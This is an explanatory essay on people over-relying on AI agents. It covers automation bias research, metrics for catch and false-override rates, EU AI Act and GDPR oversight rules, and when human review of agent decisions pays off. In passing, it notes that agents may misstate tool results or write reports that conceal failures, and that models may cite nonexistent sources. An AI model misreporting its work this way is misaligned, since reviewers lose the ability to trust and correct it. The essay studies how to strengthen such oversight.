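# Over-Reliance on AI Agents in Decision-Making, and How to Catch Their Errors and Bias

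## What over-reliance on an AI agent is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on an AI agent means accepting incorrect work from it or handing it a decision it should not make. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes a series of steps towards it without instruction at each step, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. Organisations that deploy agents commonly appoint a reviewer to check the agent's work and catch its errors. This is a form of human oversight, which means that a person monitors and checks an AI system and has the power to stop or overrule it. Reviewers can fail by letting errors through or by spoiling correct work.

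Researchers have not settled on one definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's centers on a language model directing its own process and tool use. The difference hardly matters to a reviewer, because under either definition the system chooses its own next step, which makes its work hard to check.

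### What changes when the AI acts

Older decision aids produced one output per case, such as a risk score for a loan applicant, and the reviewer compared it with the file. Chatbots produce longer, more open-ended output. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that a long text or a piece of code often has no single correct version to check it against. A chatbot's answer still has no effect until somebody uses it, but agents, as described in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), run code, manage files and work across several applications with less human oversight.

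Suppose a manager asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of a part and order 500 of them. The agent searches, reads price lists, converts currencies, drops two suppliers that lack a certificate, fills in the order form and pays. If it misread a price early on, the final summary will look just as tidy, and a manager who reads only the summary will see no sign of the mistake. Reading everything is not a good solution either, because agents generate intermediate material faster than people can meaningfully review it, as Mitchell and colleagues describe. Some of that material is also unreliable, since an agent may misstate what a tool returned or write a report that conceals a failure.

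Errors also accumulate over a long run. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and no mistakes are corrected, only about 60% of runs will be free of mistakes. An agent can also delete a file or send a payment before anyone checks the step, so a reviewer may spot the error too late to prevent it.

### The vocabulary and where it came from

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. A traveller who books a connection that an agent found, without noticing that the second flight leaves from a different airport, has over-relied on the agent, even if they are sceptical about AI in general. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting a correct output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance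 Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own knowledge. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following bad advice, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction without looking at the sentence. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer misses a typing mistake because the spell-checker did not underline it.

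Complacency is paying less attention because one assumes that all is well, as when a driver stops checking over their shoulder because the blind-spot light has always worked. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is known to be more accurate. For example, a commuter deletes a route planner after one bad detour and goes back to guessing, even though they lose more time that way.

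Most of these terms come from aviation and control rooms. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, after watching pilots in a simulated flight make both kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated hiring advice, quotes their formal definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

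Linda Skitka, who worked with Mosier, then tested whether automation causes people to miss events or whether they would miss them anyway. In the first experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

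In that experiment, the students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, so the aid helped more than over-reliance hurt. The aided students also underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can trust a system less than it deserves and still follow it when it is wrong, which is a good reason not to measure over-reliance with a questionnaire about trust.

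Over-reliance appears in professionals as well as in students in a laboratory. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experimenters deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the results show how much bad advice can affect accuracy, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

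In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley placed over-reliance in a broader scheme of how people interact with automation: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance. Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers or managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the person. Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" (1983) belong to the same tradition. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives one example of misuse and one of disuse. In the first, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In the second, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

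Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that the terms "complacency" and "over-reliance" blame the operator before anyone has looked at the cause. Their case was software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. A tool tuned to miss little also marks many harmless spots. The radiologist spends time dismissing them, has less time for the rest of the image, and may overlook a cancer there. The radiologist then performs worse with the tool without having trusted it too much. The objection seems right, and it limits what the measures below can show. A count of accepted errors measures how often review failed, but finding out why requires other evidence.

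### Approving, monitoring, or reading the result afterwards

Over-reliance takes different forms depending on the reviewer's position relative to the agent. Engineers have graded such positions for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five roles for the user of an agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Three positions matter most for the person checking the work.

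A shop can oversee an agent that handles refund requests in at least three ways. In the first, an employee must approve each refund before any money moves. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, a paper on the EU's AI Act, uses the common term for this, a human "in" the loop. Over-reliance here is an error of commission, such as approving a refund to the wrong account. In the second, refunds go out automatically while the employee watches and can halt them, which is called a human "on" the loop. The typical failure is then an error of omission, because a wrong refund goes out if the employee does nothing. In the third, the employee sees only a weekly list of refunds already paid. Spotting a wrong one still helps, but the shop then has to get its money back.

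Authors use these terms somewhat differently. For Feng and colleagues, an "approver" responds only when the agent reaches a type of action marked in advance as risky, so most actions go ahead without approval. Their more useful point is that developers can choose the reviewer's role separately from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can be designed to stop and ask before every action.

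### Counting the four outcomes

Suppose an agent makes 200 yes-or-no recommendations on expense claims, and a later audit finds that 180 were right and 20 were wrong. The reviewer, who did not know which were wrong, accepted 171 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Each recommendation falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it was right and whether the reviewer accepted it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
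|---|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 171 (correct acceptance) | 9 (false override) | 180 |
| Agent wrong | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 (catch) | 20 |
| Total | 185 | 15 | 200 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepted (14/20 = 70%). The catch rate is its complement, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer detected and corrected (6/20 = 30%). The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejected (9/180 = 5%). Each of those nine rejections is a false override, in which the reviewer changed a right recommendation to a wrong one.

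Because each answer is yes or no, every rejection reverses the outcome. The reviewer corrected six of the agent's errors but introduced nine new ones, so 171 + 6 = 177 of the 200 final decisions were right. That is 88.5%, lower than the 90% the agent would have scored alone.

The acceptance rate, the easiest figure for a software dashboard to report, shows none of this. Here it is 185/200 = 92.5%. It would be the same for a reviewer who accepted all 180 right recommendations and only 5 wrong ones, with a final accuracy of 97.5%, and for one who accepted all 20 wrong recommendations and 165 right ones, with a final accuracy of 82.5%.

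The general rule is short. Let *p* be the agent's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Then

final accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

and review raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pf*. At 90% accuracy the catch rate has to exceed nine times the false-override rate, so this reviewer needed more than 45% and managed 30%. With an agent that is right 98% of the time the multiple rises to 49, and a reviewer who overrides 5% of right outputs cannot break even by catching every single error. Better agents thus make under-reliance more expensive. They also make over-reliance harder to measure. Even here the 70% rests on 20 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%.

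Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If the six catches were large frauds and the nine false overrides only delayed lunch receipts, the company is better off with the reviewer. When more than two answers are possible, rejecting a wrong answer is not always a catch, because the reviewer may replace it with another wrong one.

Researchers often also want to know what the person would have decided without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. This design separates two cases that the four cells combine. Of the 14 wrong recommendations accepted above, the reviewer might have reached the same wrong answer alone in eight, so the agent's advice would have turned a right decision into a wrong one only in the other six.

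Two other popular measures have the same flaw as the acceptance rate. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the advice, and the switch fraction is how often they change their first answer after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis note that neither accounts for whether the advice was right. The experiments are also limited as evidence about agents, because in 20 of the 22 the participants were novices, mostly judging one piece of advice at a time. Someone reviewing an agent's finished work usually hasn't formed an answer before seeing it.

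### Where nobody knows the right answer

Every figure above depends on the audit that identified the 20 wrong recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures assume an output is either correct or incorrect and that there is a known truth to compare it with, and that open-ended work rarely meets either condition. If an agent writes a ten-page market report with two false figures, and the reviewer corrects one of them and keeps the rest, the reviewer has neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the report. The four cells can be used only after someone splits the report into separate claims and checks each one.

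Ibrahim and colleagues suggest some substitutes, such as measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version. This measures adoption rather than error, because a flawless draft should be kept whole. Another substitute is to ask whether the person reached the goal. This is closer to what people care about, but the outcome also depends on luck, since a carefully chosen supplier can go bankrupt for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

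Judgment calls, where each option is defensible on the evidence, do not fit in the table. If an agent recommends one of two well-qualified candidates and the manager agrees, there was no wrong answer for the manager to catch. A manager who agrees 95% of the time may be deferring to the agent or may independently favour the same candidates, and we cannot tell which from the agreement rate. The facts behind the recommendation can still go into the table, such as whether the candidate holds the licence that the agent listed.

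The table also leaves out the second half of the definition of over-reliance, which is handing over a decision that the system should not make. If a manager lets an agent choose which employee to dismiss, the delegation can be wrong even if the choice passes every later check.

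## Deciding which of an agent's decisions need a human check

An agent that handles hundreds of cases a day makes more decisions than anyone can check, so somebody has to choose which ones to check. European Union law determines part of that choice. For most everyday agent work, the organisation has to work out for itself whether a check would catch enough errors to be worth doing, and sometimes a check makes the results worse.

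### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for hiring and credit scoring, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that orders spare parts normally would not. The Act splits the duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

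The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt.

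Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act names, and providers only have to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of it. A warning in the manual might meet this duty, but a reviewer who knows about the bias can still approve a wrong output. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how long the reviewer has for each file.

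The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If a company asked a trainee to check an agent's shortlists but did not let the trainee change them, it would fall short of Article 26 even if the trainee read every application, because the trainee would lack the necessary authority.

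Article 4 applies much more widely, to all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI in an informed way. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and adds that nobody has to guarantee a specific level in any individual. The lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies most.

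The new duty still has some force. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations need no certificate, standard course or AI officer, but poor literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It recommends that organisations keep a record of what they did.

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 4 applies now, but the Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then will come under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that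 uses an agent to rank applicants in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer, but it already has duties under data protection law.

### When a person's role is only nominal

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

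The word "solely" suggests that an organization could easily avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the system produces. The leading judgment on a closely related arrangement is *Case C‑634/21* (2023) from the CJEU, the EU's highest court, which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

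The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also noted that if only the bank's final act counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if the affected person never complains.

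Under the ruling, actual practice matters more than job titles. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the result depends on a factual finding about how banks treated low scores. The court did not set an agreement rate above which a person's role becomes nominal, and that rate alone could not settle the question.

Suppose an agent rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants and passes the other 100 to a manager, who reads their applications closely and interviews ten people. Nobody checks the 900 rejections, so on the reasoning in SCHUFA they look like automated decisions, however carefully the manager reviews the other 100.

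Regulators likewise reject token human review. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* summarises their position as requiring a reviewer who has the authority to overturn the outcome and understands the case well enough to judge all the evidence. An employer can document that authority fairly easily, but it is much harder to show that the reviewer knows enough to notice an error.

### The objection that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools

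Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two problems. Evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and as a result the policies make faulty or controversial tools look acceptable without fixing them. An agency can adopt a risk score it knows is weak, say that an official makes the final decision, and blame the official when something goes wrong. The agency and the vendor avoid responsibility, and the public gets a false sense of security.

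*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen that supports the first part of the argument. Participants read case files of people awaiting trial and made decisions about them with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. A policy that relied on those participants to correct the score's bias would have failed.

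Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because the phrase implies safety without describing what the person does. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that a reviewer can find an error in a general-purpose AI's work, such as an intelligence analysis, only by already knowing the right answer or working it out independently. An organisation then cannot have both the time saved by automation and the safety of careful review.

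That last argument holds for some work but is too strong as a general rule. A reviewer can check in a minute whether a supplier holds a safety certificate, even if the agent took an hour to find that supplier. But checking whether the agent missed a better supplier could mean repeating the whole search. An agent still saves time after review when checking its work is much quicker than doing it, and this varies between decisions, even within a single task.

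*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) responds to Green's claim that people cannot oversee these systems. It accepts that the evidence is mixed but points to cases where operators did catch errors by automated systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats four requirements for oversight from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person who checks refunds would need to be able to stop the payment, see the customer's account, be alert enough to use both abilities, and want to find errors rather than clear the queue. Paying that person by the number of refunds cleared weakens their motive to find errors.

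The replies show that oversight can work, which Green's evidence does not rule out. They do not show that it works under a typical policy, and most of Green's argument still holds. Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. Private companies have no equivalent of that public approval, but they can still be required to show that their reviewers catch errors before counting those reviewers as a safeguard.

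### What a review is worth

Whether to review a type of decision is partly a question of arithmetic. The average gain from reviewing one case is

net value per review = *p·c·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·M* − *R*.

Here *p* is the agent's error rate (in the earlier accuracy formula, *p* stood for the share it got right), *c* is the catch rate and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through. The false-override rate is *f*, the loss from a false override is *M*, and *R* is the cost of the review, including the reviewer's time and any delay. The formula subtracts the losses from changing correct outputs and the cost of the review from the losses that the reviewer prevents.

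Suppose an agent approves supplier invoices and gets 2% of them wrong, at an average cost of $5,000 per error. A human reviewer catches 40% of the errors but wrongly blocks 1% of correct invoices, and each wrong block costs $500 in late fees and apologies. Each review costs $12. The caught errors save 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $40 per invoice, and the wrong blocks cost 0.98 × 0.01 × $500 = $4.90, so each review saves about $23 after its own cost. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.5%, the caught errors save only $10 per invoice and each review loses about $7. With the other figures unchanged, review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.85%.

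| Case | Error rate | Cost of an error | Value of catches | False overrides | Review | Net per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2% | $5,000 | $40.00 | −$4.90 | −$12 | +$23.10 |
| Better agent | 0.5% | $5,000 | $10.00 | −$4.98 | −$12 | −$6.98 |
| Better agent, larger invoices | 0.5% | $50,000 | $100.00 | −$4.98 | −$12 | +$83.02 |
| Original agent, errors easy to undo | 2% | $200 | $1.60 | −$4.90 | −$12 | −$15.30 |

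Even when an agent rarely makes mistakes, its decisions can be worth checking if each mistake is expensive. Reviewing the better agent's decisions starts to save money once an average error costs more than about $8,500. A company might therefore stop checking routine invoices but keep checking the few very large ones, even though the agent handles both equally well.

Irreversibility matters because it raises *L*. Suppose a bank can recall a mistaken payment for $200 if someone notices in time, which happens for nine errors in ten. The average error then costs 0.9 × $200 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $680, and reviewing every case loses money even at the 2% error rate. If the bank cannot recall the payment, an error costs $5,000 again, so reviewing before the payment saves money, while reviewing afterward is nearly useless for that case.

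The reviewer's quality matters as much as the agent's. The reviewer of expense claims in the earlier example caught 30% of errors and overrode 5% of correct outputs. If that person reviewed the invoice agent's work at a 2% error rate, each review would save $30 in caught errors but lose $24.50 through false overrides and cost $12, a net loss of $6.50. Most organisations know what a review costs but have never measured *c* or *f*, and reviewers' measured catch rates are often lower than their managers would guess.

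The formula treats errors as independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If an agent reads the date 03/04 as 4 March when a supplier means 3 April, it will make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier. Catching the first one lets the company fix them all, so that catch is worth much more than one *L*. This is a good reason to keep reviewing a sample even when checking every case is no longer worthwhile.

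The formula also measures every outcome in money and lets many small gains outweigh a rare disaster. A hospital may reasonably refuse to accept a small risk of a death in exchange for faster paperwork. If a bank denies someone credit, that person has a right to human intervention even if it costs more than it saves.

### When a person makes the result worse

A human check can make an agent's decisions worse. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in tasks where people made a decision, and results were significantly better in tasks where they created something, such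 as text. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person hurt when the AI was better.

The comparison is demanding, because an organisation does not always know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. People working with AI usually beat people working alone. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, before agents were in wide use. But the finding about relative skill should worry anyone who appoints a reviewer to check a system that outperforms the reviewer, and systems have improved a great deal since then.

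*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) shows in detail how a skilled person can lose accuracy. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

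The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their answers moved towards those estimates. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did help them.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its estimate as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 70% after seeing the same shadow. If their estimates were independent, they would combine to about 84%. But if both rest entirely on that shadow,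 the right answer is still 70%.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the cases, given how the radiologists actually behaved. Most patients were best left either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Assisted diagnosis would have been best for many more patients if the radiologists had combined the information correctly. The result is a reason not to pair people with AI by default, though training that corrects the two mistakes might make pairing the better choice for more patients.

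Newer systems widen the skill gap. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians, who worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

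Those figures compare the AI with physicians working separately, so they do not measure what happens when a physician reviews the AI's diagnosis, but they give a rough idea of how often an override would be justified. If the two made their errors independently, only the AI would be right in about 53% of the hard cases, and only the physician in about 6%. A physician who overrode the AI at every disagreement would therefore overturn almost nine correct diagnoses for each wrong one corrected. On the emergency cases, the ratio would be between four and five to one. A physician who checks a proposed diagnosis may do better, because noticing that a diagnosis does not fit a test result is easier than finding the right diagnosis from scratch. But the physician would need a specific reason to override the AI, beyond having reached a different diagnosis.

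### Two designs that worked

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is usual in Europe.

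*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

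A radiologist still looked at every image. The saving came from dropping the second reading where it was least likely to find anything. Part of the benefit therefore did not depend on anyone combining two opinions correctly. This helps explain how the trial could succeed even though the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gained nothing on average from AI estimates.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that sorts emails staff have reported as suspicious. Security analysts usually decide which of these emails are malicious. Most are harmless, but analysts still spend much of their time checking them. The agent closes the reports it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to the analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each received 25 emails. One group had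 no AI. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third worked through a queue in the same order without knowing that an agent had arranged it.

Bono estimates that analysts who reviewed only the agent's "malicious" pile would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. This assumes the agent classifies every email correctly, as it did with the 93 in the sample. If the agent is less accurate and malicious emails are more common, the estimate falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, 83% of the improvement came from reading fewer harmless emails, and the rest came from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

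The agent made no errors on the sample, so Bono planted some. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw its verdict made the same mistake, compared with 48% of those working without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17% of those without AI. Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

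Bono concludes that analysts should not read the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. Whether this is right depends on how harmful a missed attack is. If the agent clears 1,000 emails and 50 are malicious, analysts who read them all would, at the rates in the trial, catch 27 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 133 of the 950 harmless ones. (The trial told analysts that such verdicts were 95% correct.) The trial gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, so reading all 1,000 would gain 108 points and lose 133. If a missed attack is a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm, the gain is 2,700 against the same 133, and reading the emails is probably worth the time.

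In both trials, the AI helped most by directing people's attention, but errors may build up in the cases people no longer check. The Swedish design limits this risk by assigning one reader to each image. An organisation using the phishing design could limit it by having people check a random sample of the cleared emails.

### Sorting the decisions

It is best to sort an agent's decisions by type of action, because one task usually mixes trivial steps with dangerous ones. An agent that restocks a warehouse reads price lists, places orders, pays new suppliers and perhaps deletes old records, so no single answer about whether a person should check its work makes sense for all of these steps.

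Some decisions should go to a person without any calculation. If a decision significantly affects someone and Article 22 of the GDPR does not allow full automation, a person with real authority has to make it. Other laws can have the same effect. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works in defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however capable the system is. An organisation may also decide on principle that people should make certain decisions, such as whom to dismiss.

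For everything else, the first consideration is how much harm the worst plausible error would do, including to people outside the organisation. The average harm can be misleading. Most wrong orders might cost $50, but an agent that can order 500 units can also order 50,000, and a spending limit costs less than having a person read every order to prevent that.

The need for a human check also depends on whether someone could undo the error, how long they would have, and whether anyone would notice in time. Reversibility is often the easiest factor to change. A company can hold payments for a day before they leave the account, or have the agent move files to an archive instead of deleting them. Either step makes the action reversible, so a review after the fact becomes useful.

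Ease of checking determines both *R* and *c*. A reviewer can confirm a bank account number in a minute by phoning the supplier. Checking a claim that "the market will grow by 8%" may take a day, and a reviewer with ten minutes will probably just judge whether it sounds right. Where a proper check is too slow, it helps to make the agent's output easier to check, for example by requiring a source for each figure. If this is impossible and the stakes are high, the work may not be suitable for an agent yet.

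Here is how the sorting might come out for a small company:

| Agent's action | If it goes wrong | Can someone undo it? | Effort to check | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders stock under $200 from a known supplier | Small loss | Yes, by returning the goods | Low | Weekly sample |
| Makes a first payment to a new supplier | Loss of the full amount | Rarely | Low, with a phone call | Approval before every payment |
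| Deletes old customer records | Possibly severe | Only with a backup | Moderate | Backup first, then a sample |
| Writes a market report for the board | A bad investment | Until the board acts on it | High | Full check of the figures behind the decision |
| Refuses a customer credit | Serious harm to the customer | Partly | High | A person decides |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar approach, with layers of human oversight based on the stakes. It combines on-the-loop monitoring with approval of the system itself, which it calls "over the loop". It also puts a person in the loop for decisions above a certain value and cases involving vulnerable people.

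Finally, an agent's track record can justify moving an action to lighter review. Several practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expect to work this way. One from the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start, and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Confidence is a poor guide unless it comes from an audit, because an agent whose errors nobody finds looks the same as one that makes none. A track record also covers only the kind of case that produced it, so a year of good reorders from domestic suppliers gives little information about reorders from foreign ones.

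A pilot in Utah loosens human review in stages. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the state has allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

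The pilot suits an approach that starts with prior approval, while nobody knows the AI's error rate, and moves to review after the fact once there is some evidence. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits how much harm an error can do, and a patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop the treatment.

The weakness is that 100 patients is a small sample. Even if the physicians found no errors among them, the true error rate could still be around 3%, and serious errors may be so much rarer that the sample would miss them. Some patients also carry more risk than others. If the list includes a retinoid, for example, which doctors generally avoid prescribing during pregnancy, it would make sense to keep requiring prior approval for anyone who might be pregnant, even long after the first 100 patients. If Nolla Health replaced the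 underlying model after patient 500, the earlier record would describe a different product, and the safest course would be to restart the count.

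## What a reviewer needs to know

A human check is worth doing only if the reviewer can recognise an error, and some errors take much more knowledge to spot than others. Anyone who knows that language models sometimes invent references can catch an invented one by looking it up. But a reviewer needs some statistics, and probably some medicine, to notice that an agent has compared two groups of patients who were never alike.

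Baseline knowledge is what anyone who uses AI output needs to know about how these systems work and fail. It is often enough to catch errors typical of AI. Advanced knowledge is expertise in the subject and in the methods for testing an AI system's work in it. Reviewers usually need it to catch errors that a competent person might also make, such as a misleading comparison.

### What baseline knowledge covers

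Most current agents run on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) teaches the public how developers train such a model, using a game in which the player takes the model's place. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word across a large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training rewards it for the kind of answer people prefer.

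None of these stages guarantees that a sentence is true, so a reference can look right but not exist. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) warn that a model may cite a nonexistent article and credit it to a real author or journal. A precise page number does not make the reference more credible, because the model can produce one as easily as the rest. Agents that search the web can also cite a real page for a figure that does not appear on it, so the reviewer has to open the source and find the figure there.

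A model's built-in knowledge stops where its training data ends. Searching the web helps, but an agent may find a three-year-old price list and present the prices as current. The date on the agent's report doesn't show how old its figures are, so the reviewer should look for the date of each important figure.

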